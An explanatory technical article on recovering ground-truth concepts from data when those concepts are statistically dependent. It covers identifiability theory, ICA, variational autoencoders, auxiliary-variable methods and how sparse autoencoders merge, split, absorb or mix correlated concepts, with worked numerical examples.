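# Recovering concepts when the ground-truth factors are statistically dependent

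## Concepts, learned units, and what it means to recover them

Concept recovery means inferring from data the separate factors that produced them. If the data are photographs, the factors may be the animal in the picture, the ground it stands on and the light. The data may also be the activations of a trained neural network, which are the numbers it computes at one of its layers for a given input. The factors may then be properties of a text, such as its sentiment or its language. Statisticians worked on a version of this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones. Machine-learning researchers now study it as disentanglement, causal representation learning and, for networks that already exist, interpretability. Many of their methods assume that the factors vary independently, but in most real data the factors are statistically dependent.

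Suppose that in a collection of photographs most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Concepts are the ground-truth factors that helped generate the data, here the animal z₁ (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and the background z₂ (+1 for grass, −1 for sand). An unknown mixing map g turns the concepts into the picture, x = g(z). An encoder f turns the picture into a list of numbers, ẑ = f(x), each of which is called a unit. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup, in which recovery depends on the composite f∘g, the map from the true concepts to the learned units.

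Separate units for the animal and the background let a user intervene on one without changing the other. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) describes a similar goal of changing an image's style while keeping its content. With separate units, the animal unit also stays correct when the correlation between animal and background changes, for instance in new photographs of cows on beaches.

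### Levels of recovery

A class of models is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a small example of a class that is not identifiable. A computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1 as for a mean of 2 and standard deviation of 2. No estimation method can tell these two settings apart, however many results it is given.

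Concepts can't meet the strict definition, because the data don't determine the order of the units or whether cows get positive or negative values. Theorists therefore prove identifiability up to stated ambiguities, meaning that every model in the class that perfectly fits the data recovers the same concepts, apart from those ambiguities. The two most important levels are recovery up to permutation and scaling, where each unit equals one concept except for order, sign and scale, and linear identifiability, where the units are an invertible linear transformation of the concepts.

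For example, an encoder with ẑ₁ = −2z₂ and ẑ₂ = 0.5z₁ multiplies the concepts by a matrix with rows (0, −2) and (0.5, 0). Each row has one nonzero entry, so each unit is a multiple of one concept. If the encoder instead uses the matrix A with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), each unit is a weighted sum of both concepts.

| Picture | Concepts (z₁, z₂) | Permuted and scaled units | Blended units |
|---|---|---|---|
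| Cow on grass | (1, 1) | (−2, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Cow on sand | (1, −1) | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Camel on grass | (−1, 1) | (−2, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Camel on sand | (−1, −1) | (2, −0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The blended encoder has lost no information, because A is invertible. The first concept is z₁ = (4/3)ẑ₁ − (2/3)ẑ₂, and anyone with labels could find these weights by linear regression. Without labels, editing a unit causes problems. To turn the cow on grass into a camel by changing only the first unit, one has to lower it from 1.5 to 0. This gives z₁ = −1 as intended, but it also raises the background to z₂ = 2, which is grassier than any picture in the collection.

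Theorems about nonlinear mixing often guarantee a level of recovery between these two, where each unit is an invertible but possibly nonlinear function of a single concept. That is usually good enough, since no unit mixes several concepts.

Ordinary training can produce linearly identifiable representations. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this for a large family of discriminative models, including models of text, images and audio. However, their theorem relates one trained model to another. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call this statistical identifiability, meaning that retraining yields the same representation up to a simple transformation. They use structural identifiability to mean agreement with the factors that generated the data. Two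 networks can agree up to a linear map even if neither has a unit for the animal, so agreement between independent training runs is weak evidence that either has found the concepts.

### Why the data alone do not settle the matter

The oldest obstacle is that independent Gaussian concepts with equal variance can't be distinguished from rotated versions of themselves. Let the concepts z be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the mixing be linear, x = Bz. For any rotation matrix P, x also equals (BPᵀ)(Pz). The rotated concepts Pz are again independent Gaussians with variance 1, so (BPᵀ, Pz) explains the data exactly as well as (B, z). For example, a 45-degree rotation replaces z₁ and z₂ with (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the ambiguity by noting that n observed Gaussian variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to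 determine the n² entries of the mixing matrix.

Independence became the usual added assumption because, for linear mixing, it nearly solves this problem by itself. The only other requirement is that at most one of the concepts can be Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than its parts, so one can recover the original concepts, up to permutation and scaling, by searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the observed variables. Darmois and Skitovich proved the underlying result in the 1950s, and independent component analysis (ICA) is built on it. ICA needs no labels and no knowledge of what the concepts are.

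Independence is no longer enough to identify the sources once the mixing map may be any smooth invertible function. Darmois gave a counterexample in 1952. Suppose we observe two numbers for each picture, its average greenness x₁ and its average brightness x₂. We can replace brightness with a rank, the share of equally green pictures that are darker. At every level of greenness this rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of greenness, and the two together still determine the original pair. Greenness therefore passes as an independent component, and so would any other smooth function of the picture. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome absurd, since any observed variable could count as a recovered source if independence were the only criterion. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen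 and Pajunen, 1998) shows how to construct families of such solutions and concludes that there are always infinitely many when the space of mixing functions is unrestricted. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 journal article on the same question is the standard reference for this non-uniqueness.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, brought the result to deep learning in a sharper form. Their theorem starts from two or more independent continuous concepts. It states that infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the concepts unchanged and yet make every new coordinate depend on every old one. The proof reduces the general case to the rotation:

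1. Convert each concept to its rank between 0 and 1, using its own cumulative distribution.
2. Convert each rank to a standard Gaussian value.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. For two concepts, the rows (0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, −0.5) will do.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

The tangled coordinates have the same distribution as the original ones, so a generative model built on them produces exactly the same pictures as the true model. An unsupervised method receives only the pictures as data. If its units match the concepts of one model, they are fully tangled with respect to the concepts of the other.

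The theorem covers only independent concepts, though Locatello and colleagues expected it to extend to dependent ones. The extension to correlated Gaussians is short, because if z has covariance Σ, then Σ^½RΣ^−½z has the same covariance for every rotation R. Dropping the independence assumption therefore does not make the concepts recoverable, and some other assumption is needed. Moran and Aragam sort the candidates into restrictions on the form of the model and richer data from several environments.

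Success is still possible in practice despite the theorem, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen method exploits. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress each input into a few noisy units and rebuild it from them. All six training methods pushed the units towards statistical independence. The random seed and the hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the team found no reliable way to identify the good models without ground-truth labels.

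### Four kinds of dependence

Concepts are dependent when their joint distribution differs from the product of their separate distributions. The prospects for recovering them vary widely with the kind of dependence. The table gives invented probabilities for two concepts, a and b, each either present (1) or absent (0).

| Kind | Example (a; b) | a=1, b=1 | a=1, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=0, b=0 | Correlation |
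|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, for comparison | cow; grass | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correlation, all combinations possible | cow; grass | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Hierarchy | animal; cow | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mutual exclusion | cow; camel | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.43 |
| Perfect co-occurrence | cow; grass | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The correlation coefficient is a poor guide to the difference. Cow and grass correlate at 0.80 in the second row, more strongly than animal and cow in the third. Yet one picture in twenty shows a cow without grass, which is direct evidence that the two are separate, while no picture shows a cow without an animal. The rows differ in their support, which is the set of combinations with nonzero probability. Only the first two rows have factorised support, meaning that every combination of individually possible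 values can occur. This distinction is exact in theory but hard to establish from a finite sample, because a combination with probability one in a million will be missing from most datasets.

Concepts that always occur together cannot be separated using the data alone. If every cow stands on grass and no camel does, "cow" and "grass" describe the same variation in the data. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language, where sentiment and topic always change together and even a method with a recovery guarantee will return a quantity that is neither. Exact physical laws produce the same situation among more than two concepts. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi and colleagues) uses the example of a circuit with a resistor, whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage are all measurable. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times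 resistance, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A unit that tracks voltage is correct, but so is an encoder that keeps only temperature and current. The problem is milder if a thermostat merely correlates temperature with current, because each can still change without the other.

Dependence usually has one of three sources. One concept may cause another, as when good pasture attracts cattle farmers, who bring cows. The two may share a cause, such as a dry climate that accounts for both sand and camels. Or the data may be collected selectively. For example, an editor who discards odd-looking photographs removes the cows on beaches, even if many cows go there. All three could produce the 0.80 in the table, and observation alone is generally not enough to tell them apart. They differ in what happens under an intervention. Sowing grass in the desert may bring cows if pasture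 attracts cattle farmers, but it will not if climate alone determines which animals live there.

### Sparse autoencoders

When the data x are the activations of a trained network, the most common unsupervised tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes the picture of activations that SAEs rely on. In this picture, each concept has a direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its concept's value. A layer can hold more concepts than it has dimensions if few are active at once, though overlapping directions interfere somewhat.

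An SAE tries to undo this sum. In its basic form it computes

u = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ),  x̂ = W_d u + b_d,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, u holds the values of the units, and column i of W_d is the direction that unit i adds when it is active. Training minimises the average over the data of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |uᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation. The second penalises unit activity, and the constant λ sets the strength of that penalty. The columns of W_d must have a fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the unit values and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some variants drop the second term and keep only the k largest unit values for each input.

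The loss contains no term for the match between units and concepts. The hope is that sparsity will produce this match, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that a sparse basis with low reconstruction error need not be unique. In a probabilistic reading, the penalty also corresponds to a separate, independent prior on each unit, because it is a sum over units and therefore the negative logarithm of a product of those priors. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that such dictionary methods are close to ICA, differing mainly in having more components than observed variables and in allowing noise. When concepts are dependent, the code with the lowest loss may therefore merge, split, absorb or mix them.

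### Scores for recovery

The most common measure of how well units match known concepts is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) computes it by taking the absolute correlation between every concept and every unit, finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and averaging over the matched pairs. The MCC is higher when each unit follows one concept. A companion score, R², measures how well a linear regression predicts the concepts from all the units together. It is high when the concepts are linearly identifiable, but it cannot detect whether individual units blend several concepts.

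The DCI scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, start from a probe, a simple model trained to predict each concept from the units. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines them using a table of importances Rᵢⱼ, the share of unit i in the prediction of concept j. The disentanglement of unit i is 1 minus the entropy of its importances, rescaled to sum to 1, with the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm. It is 1 if the unit helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. Completeness applies the same formula to each concept's importances across the units, so it is 1 when the probe uses only one unit to predict the concept. Disentanglement therefore penalises merging concepts in one unit, completeness penalises splitting a concept across units, and informativeness measures only how accurate the predictions are.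 If the probe is linear, there are as many units as concepts, and all variables have variance 1, then perfect scores on all three imply recovery up to permutation and sign.

The two encoders from the first table show how much the scores can differ. The figures below follow from the definitions when the probe is linear and importance is measured by the size of its weights.

| Score | Permuted and scaled units | Blended units, concepts independent | Blended units, correlation 0.80 |
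|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| R² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disentanglement | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The blended encoder is the same in the last two columns, but its MCC rises almost to the maximum in the last one. When cows and grass tend to appear together, a unit that partly encodes grass correlates well with cows. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues derived this inflation for Gaussian concepts and found blended encoders with an MCC as high as 0.97. They constructed the encoders by formula instead of training them, so the inflation comes from the score. It doesn't affect a unit that encodes only the difference z₁ − z₂. The disentanglement score has the opposite problem. It is so low for the blended encoder, at 0.08, that the encoder is hard to distinguish from one that has learned nothing, even though a regression could undo the blend.

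The number of units also distorts these scores, which matters for SAEs because they have thousands of units. When the same team computed the MCC for units of pure random noise, with as many units as concepts and half as many units as samples, it was 0.83. The MCC also stayed at 1 for an encoder that kept one concept and dropped the rest, since only matched pairs count. As the number of units per concept rose from 1.5 to 10, the disentanglement score of a linearly blended encoder rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 with no real improvement in the encoder. An MCC from a large dictionary and a few hundred labelled examples therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a random encoder.

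Changing the test data is one remedy for scores inflated by correlation between concepts. For SAE units, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) picks the best unit for each concept on a training set, then measures that unit's correlation with the concept on a test set where the concepts are uncorrelated. This version lets two concepts share a unit, but sharing limits the score because the squares of a unit's correlations with uncorrelated concepts cannot add up to more than 1. A unit that correlates equally with animal and background can reach at most 0.71 with either, however high its correlations were on the original photographs.

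## Why methods that assume independence fail on dependent concepts

Many implementations of linear ICA first whiten the data by applying a linear transformation that makes the outputs uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. They then rotate the outputs until they are as independent as possible. Rotation keeps whitened outputs uncorrelated, so these methods can only return uncorrelated units. If animal and background correlate at 0.80 in the photographs, such a method cannot recover both concepts, however much data it receives.

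### What whitening does to correlated concepts

Suppose the two concepts have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Let Σ be their covariance matrix and Σ^½ the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. Every encoder with whitened outputs has the form ẑ = RΣ^−½z, where R is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The correlations between its units and the concepts are the entries of RΣ^½. The average correlation between the units and their matched concepts is highest when R is the identity, so the best uncorrelated units correlate at 0.894 with their own concept and at 0.447 with the other.

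Both units are blends despite the high MCC of 0.894. The first, ẑ₁ = 1.49z₁ − 0.75z₂, gives the background half the weight of the animal, with the opposite sign, so its value for a cow is three times as high on sand (2.24) as on grass (0.75). As with the earlier blended encoder, editing this unit alone would also change the background.

Testing on photographs where the concepts are uncorrelated does not expose this through the MCC, which stays at 0.894. What changes is the unit's correlation with the other concept, which goes from 0.447 to −0.447. The same calculation for other strengths of correlation shows how slowly the MCC falls:

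| Correlation between concepts | Unit and its own concept (MCC) | Unit and the other concept | Weight on the other concept for each 1 on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.995 | 0.101 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.259 | −0.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.894 | 0.447 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.810 | 0.586 | −0.72 |

These are upper limits, because ICA picks the rotation that makes its outputs most independent, without using the concepts. If the two concepts correlate at 0.80, a rotation that yields their sum and difference has an MCC of 0.63. The outcome also depends on the source of the correlation. Suppose pasture makes cows more likely, so that the animal is z₁ = 0.8z₂ + 0.6e, where z₂ is the background and e is non-Gaussian and independent of z₂. The independent components are then z₂ and e. ICA recovers the background perfectly, but its other output is e, the part of the animal that the background doesn't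 explain, which correlates with the animal at 0.6.

Causal discovery uses this behaviour. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) describes LiNGAM, which applies ICA to observed variables and infers from the result which ones cause which. LiNGAM requires the causally related variables to be observed directly. When they are observed only through an unknown mixing matrix, ICA returns the product of the mixing matrix and the causal matrix, and cannot separate the two.

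Linear theory allows some dependence. Forré notes that if the concepts fall into groups that are independent of each other but dependent inside, one can recover the groups, though only up to an invertible linear mix within each. If light varied independently of animal and background, it would get its own unit, and animal and background would share a two-dimensional block. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that individual sources remain identifiable under pairwise mean independence, which requires the average of each source to stay the same whatever value another source takes. Two financial series whose swings grow and shrink together can satisfy this condition, but cow and grass can't because they are correlated, and mean independence implies zero correlation.

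### A factorised prior rules out the right answer

Variational autoencoders run into a similar problem with nonlinear mixing. They usually treat the units as draws from a fixed prior distribution in which every unit is independent of the others, such as a standard Gaussian. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, asked what happens if such a model fits data from dependent concepts perfectly. Their Proposition 1 makes three assumptions:

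- The model's prior over the units is fixed and factorises, p(ẑ) = Πᵢ p(ẑᵢ).
- The true distribution of the concepts, p*(z), does not factorise.
- Some smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse turns p*(z) into p(ẑ).

A representation is disentangled here if each unit is a function of one concept. According to the proposition, the model can match the data distribution if and only if its units are entangled.

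Suppose each unit depends on one concept. Each concept can then be computed from its own unit, and since the units are independent under the prior, the concepts must also be independent in the model. In reality the concepts are dependent, so the model has the wrong distribution of concepts and therefore of pictures, at least when each picture determines its concepts. An entangled model avoids this mismatch by using the map from the third assumption, which turns dependent concepts into independent units. In the proof, both models use the true process from concepts to pictures, so only the prior causes the mismatch.

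The best disentangled model, in which the concepts are independent, has a lower average log likelihood than the true distribution. The gap equals the mutual information between the concepts, which is zero only when they are independent. For two Gaussian concepts, the gap is 0.51 nats per picture at correlation 0.80 and 0.02 at correlation 0.20. For the binary cow and grass concepts with correlation 0.80, it is 0.37 nats. The disentangled model would put a cow on sand in a quarter of its pictures, whereas only one in twenty real pictures shows a cow on sand.

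When the concepts are dependent and the prior is factorised, the disentangled solution no longer has the best likelihood, so fitting the data more closely moves the model away from it. This is worse than the older impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues, under which the disentangled solution is at least one of many with the best likelihood. Träuble and colleagues conclude only that likelihood-based methods might have a bias against disentanglement, because practical training maximises a bound on the likelihood and has other biases. They then tested the effect of these biases in 4,260 trained models.

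Letting the model learn a dependent prior removes the penalty, but the disentangled solution is once again one of many, and choosing it requires more information.

### Independence given an observed variable

One source of further information is a second observation y that accompanies each picture, such as the region where the photographer took it. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call y an auxiliary variable. They assume that the concepts are independent within each of its values, so that

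log p(z | y) = q₁(z₁, y) + … + qₙ(zₙ, y).

In other applications, y could be a time segment, the recent past of a time series, a class label or the sound that goes with an image.

Concepts that satisfy this condition can still be strongly dependent overall. Suppose half the photographs come from pasture country, where 94.7% of the animals are cows and, independently, 94.7% of the backgrounds are grass. The other half come from a desert, where both figures are 5.3%. Pooling the regions gives 45% cows on grass, 5% cows on sand and a correlation of 0.80, the same as in the earlier table of dependent concepts. The correlation arises only because the averages of the two concepts change together between regions. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives a continuous version, in which two signals depend on the same random angle. The signals are independent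 once the angle is known, but ICA cannot separate even a linear mixture of them.

Conditional independence is not enough, because the old counterexamples still apply within a single region. The auxiliary variable must also change the concepts' distributions in enough different ways to rule out those counterexamples. For example, if two independent Gaussian concepts both have variance 1 in the first region, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two units that are also independent. If the first concept has variance 4 in a second region and nothing else changes, the same rotated units have a correlation of 0.6 there, which rules them out.

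Hyvärinen and colleagues turn this into a general condition, the Assumption of Variability. For n concepts, y must take at least 2n + 1 values, so two concepts require at least five values and a hundred require at least 201. Across these values, the slopes and curvatures of the functions qᵢ must change in 2n linearly independent ways. If the condition holds, a suitable network with unlimited data recovers every concept up to an invertible function of that concept alone. The network learns by distinguishing real pairs (x, y) from pairs in which y has been shuffled.

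The proof compares two models that both fit the data. For each value of y, the log density of the true concepts equals the log density of the units plus a term for how the map between them stretches space. That term does not depend on y, so subtracting the equation for one value of y from the equation for another cancels it. Both sides are then sums of functions of single variables. Differentiating with respect to two different units makes the units' side zero. On the concepts' side, the 2n changes in slope and curvature give enough equations to force every concept to depend on only one unit.

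*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) builds the same idea into a generative model, the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE). The iVAE replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on y, and under which the concepts are independent given y. Each concept's distribution belongs to an exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian, and has k parameters that y can change. The theorem requires nk + 1 suitably varied values of y. It also allows added noise and more observed variables than concepts.

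The exception is when the concepts are Gaussian and y changes only their means. They can then be recovered at best up to a linear blend, because rotating the concepts and their means together leaves the data unchanged. But if the concepts are independent given y, they can correlate overall only if their means move together. So for Gaussian concepts, y must shift the means to account for the correlation and also change the variances to make the concepts separable.

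In simulations with five concepts and 40 time segments, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while three autoencoders without the auxiliary variable failed. However, Khemakhem and colleagues drew each concept's parameters independently in every segment, so the concepts had no systematic tendency to move together. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the claim about nonlinear mixing than for recovery under strong overall correlation. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed in the published paper that the theorem covered discrete observations, but they withdrew this in a corrigendum after finding an error in the proof.

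Less is known about how much data these methods need. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) studies this for models with an auxiliary variable, but assumes that the sources are independent even before conditioning on that variable.

### Dependence that remains after conditioning

The region will rarely explain all of the dependence. Within pasture country, cows may still prefer grass to the occasional sandy patch. The log density then contains an extra term c(z₁, z₂, y) that does not split into a part for each concept, so the proof no longer holds. Proposition 1 also applies within each region. If each unit of an iVAE follows one concept, the model treats the concepts as independent there, so it cannot match the data. An entangled iVAE may not match the data perfectly either, because it must use the same map in every region.

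The proof does leave room for one kind of remaining dependence. If the extra term is the same for every value of y, it cancels in the subtraction just as the stretching term does. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, developed this into independently modulated component analysis, which assumes

p(z | y) = μ(z) exp(Σᵢ Tᵢ(zᵢ)·λᵢ(y) − Γ(y)).

The function μ can contain any dependence between the concepts but must not change with the auxiliary variable y. This variable acts on each concept separately through λᵢ(y), and Γ(y) normalizes the distribution. The theorem shows that, with enough variation in y and suitable functions Tᵢ, each concept can be recovered up to a transformation of its own.

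The correlation between concepts can change with y even when μ is fixed. Suppose μ is Gaussian with unit variances and correlation 0.80, and y adds 2 to each concept's precision (its diagonal entry in the inverse covariance matrix). The correlation falls to 0.47, although the term linking the concepts has not changed. The model does not allow y to change that term, as would happen if farmers in one region fenced their cows onto the grass and farmers in another let them wander.

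The simulations in *ICE-BeeM* used this Gaussian construction with five concepts. ICE-BeeM recovered them better than iVAE and an earlier nonlinear ICA method, most clearly when the mixing network had four layers. Khemakhem and colleagues attribute the gap to the other two methods' assumption of conditional independence, which the data violated. The comparison shows that this assumption matters in practice, but the data were generated to fit ICE-BeeM's own assumptions.

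More recent theorems allow other kinds of remaining dependence and generally guarantee less. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) assumes that some of the concepts are observed and uses them as auxiliary variables. The other concepts may stay dependent within groups, in which case the method aims to recover whole groups rather than their individual members. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) lets concepts cause one another and uses differences between environments to recover the full causal graph. Each unit may still mix its concept with that concept's "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly cause all of the concept's direct effects. For example, if pasture brings cows and cows cause no other concept, pasture is a surrounding parent of cows, and the cow unit may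 partly encode pasture.

### Conditioning on the concepts themselves

Labels for the concepts allow a more direct approach. One might expect them to solve the problem on their own, but Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, show that they do not when the data are noisy. In their linear example, x₁ and x₂ are noisy measurements of two labelled Gaussian concepts with correlation 0.80. They compare three ways to train one unit per concept and test each on data where the correlation has gone:

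| Training objective | Weights on (x₁, x₂) when predicting z₁ | Variance explained, correlation 0.80 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | (0.81, 0.14) | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction error, with independent units | (1.07, −0.46) | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction error, with conditionally independent units | (1, 0) | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The figures match a noise variance of 0.1, although the paper gives 0.01. Minimizing prediction error alone blends the animal with the background, because the background helps predict the animal when the view of it is noisy. Requiring the units to be independent gives a worse result, with weights that resemble those from whitening and subtract the other concept at a little under half strength. Funke and colleagues prove more generally that if two concepts share information and their units share none, at least one unit must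 lack some information about its own concept. Two units that fully determined their concepts would have to be as dependent as the concepts are.

The third objective minimises conditional mutual information, the dependence between the units that remains once a concept is known. It requires I(ẑ₁; ẑ₂ | z₁) = 0 and I(ẑ₁; ẑ₂ | z₂) = 0. Under the first condition, the two units must not vary together when we look only at cows. An animal unit that also responds to grass fails this test because it varies with the background unit even among cows, while one that responds only to the animal varies just by its own noise. The second condition tests the background unit in the same way, by holding the background fixed. The units can still be correlated overall because the concepts are correlated.

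For images, Funke and colleagues enforce the conditions with a second network. They take examples that share a label, such as all the smiling faces, and shuffle the values of the smile unit (in practice a group of coordinates) among them. The second network learns to tell shuffled examples from real ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. On celebrity photographs in which being male and smiling correlated at 0.80, a classifier trained only to predict the labels misclassified 49% of the rare non-smiling men. The conditional objective cut this to 25%. The method still helped when many labels were missing, but the shuffling works only for discrete concepts, and the concepts to separate must be specified in advance, so the method cannot discover unknown ones.

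Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for labels by conditioning on a unit's own past values and the agent's past actions instead of the true concept. Their agents learn to control simulated bodies from images in which concepts are correlated, for example an object's colour and the position of a joint. Conditioning on actions alone would not be enough, because actions depend on both concepts, and conditioning on a shared effect can create new dependence between its causes. In theory, the method should condition on the whole history, but the team used only the previous time step to keep training manageable. When the correlation changed, the average return was 77% higher than with the same learning algorithm without this objective. Return measures success at the task, which can improve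 without each unit matching one concept.

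## Why sparse objectives merge, split, absorb or mix dependent concepts

The methods in the previous section fail because they push units towards independence. Dependence affects a sparse autoencoder (SAE) differently, by determining which concepts are active together. A unit for a frequent combination can lower the loss more than a unit for a single concept.

Two concepts are enough to derive each failure. Suppose an activation is x = z₁a + z₂b, where a and b are orthogonal unit vectors and z₁ and z₂ are each 1 if the corresponding concept is present and 0 if it is absent. On each input, the SAE's units take the non-negative values that minimise the loss from the first section, with penalty strength λ and no bias unless stated. The frequencies below are invented, and the derivations are elementary arithmetic on them, not published results.

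### Merging and splitting

Suppose two concepts each occur in 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together in 1% of inputs. If they occur together in 8%, their correlation is 0.78. The table gives the average squared error and the average L1 penalty (the sum of the unit values, before multiplying by λ) for three dictionaries. For each input, the unit values are the ones with the lowest L1 penalty among those that minimize the squared error.

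| Unit directions | Error, correlated | Error, independent | L1 cost, correlated | L1 cost, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/√2 only | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| a, b and (a + b)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.194 |

The first row shows merging, where a single unit represents both concepts. The unit reconstructs a + b exactly, but when only one concept is present, its best reconstruction is (a + b)/2, which has a squared error of 0.5. One concept occurs without the other in 4% of inputs in the correlated case and 18% in the independent case, so the average errors are 0.02 and 0.09.

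Merging is worthwhile only if the freed unit can be put to better use. Suppose a third concept, orthogonal to the others and of the same size, has no unit yet. Giving it one lowers the error by an amount equal to its frequency. Ignoring the penalty, merging the correlated pair therefore lowers the total error if the third concept occurs in more than 2% of inputs, while merging the independent pair does so only if it occurs in more than 9%. For independent concepts, merging is also hardly better than leaving one of them without a unit, which raises the error by 0.10, or by 0.09 if the decoder has a bias.

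Splitting is the opposite case, in which the SAE has more units than concepts. When both concepts are present, a third unit along (a + b)/√2 can represent them with an activation of 1.414, replacing two units with activations of 1. This reduces the sum of activations by 0.586 on each such input, or on average by 0.047 for the correlated pair and 0.006 for the independent pair. The unit for a is then active only when a occurs without b, which for the correlated pair is a fifth of a's occurrences. A ReLU encoder can implement this if that unit computes a − b, so that b cancels a.

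Independent concepts can also split, though the gain is only an eighth as large. With λ = 0.1, and accounting for the slight shrinkage of unit values that the penalty causes, a combined unit for the correlated pair improves the objective more than a unit for a new concept if the new concept occurs in fewer than about 0.5% of inputs. For the independent pair, the threshold is about 0.06%. As an SAE grows and runs out of common concepts to represent, it should split the strongly co-occurring pairs first.

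### Absorption

Now let b occur only where a does, as "cow" occurs only where "animal" does. The parent a occurs in 10% of inputs and the child b in 8%. With separate units along a and b, every child input activates two units and has an L1 penalty of 2. Replacing the direction b with (a + b)/√2 leaves the reconstruction exact, but each child input now activates only one unit, at a value of 1.41. The average L1 penalty falls by 0.047, the same reduction as in the splitting example but without an extra unit.

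The parent's unit does not activate on 80% of the inputs that contain the parent. Someone inspecting it would find a unit for "animal, but not a cow", while the other unit adds both "animal" and "cow" to the reconstruction.

Careful initialization would not prevent this. As the child's direction turns from b towards a, the L1 penalty on a child input falls from 2 to 1.77 at 15 degrees, 1.58 at 30 degrees and 1.41 at 45 degrees, where the parent's unit is zero on child inputs and cannot go lower. Gradient descent can therefore move from the correct dictionary to the absorbing one without the loss ever rising.

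Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. When b occurs without a, the absorbing dictionary reconstructs the input with a squared error of about 0.5. At λ = 0.1, it still has a lower loss than the correct dictionary as long as b occurs alone less than about 12% as often as it occurs with a. At intermediate rates, a dictionary whose direction for b turns only partway toward the absorbing direction can have a lower loss than both.

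### Mixed directions

Mixing occurs when a concept has no unit of its own but is correlated with a concept that has one. Suppose a occurs in 30% of inputs, b in 10% and both in 8%, and that one linear unit with a bias has to represent them. The direction with the least squared error is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The variances are 0.21 and 0.09 and the covariance is 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.05. The angle θ between the best direction and a satisfies

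tan 2θ = 2 × 0.05 / (0.21 − 0.09),

so the unit tilts about 20 degrees towards b. Its direction is 0.94a + 0.34b, and its error is 0.072, compared with 0.090 for a alone.

If the concepts occur together in 3% of inputs, the covariance and the tilt are both zero. If they never occur together, the covariance is −0.03 and the unit tilts 13 degrees away from b. An SAE with too few units can therefore give one concept's unit a negative component of another concept just because the second tends to be absent when the first is present.

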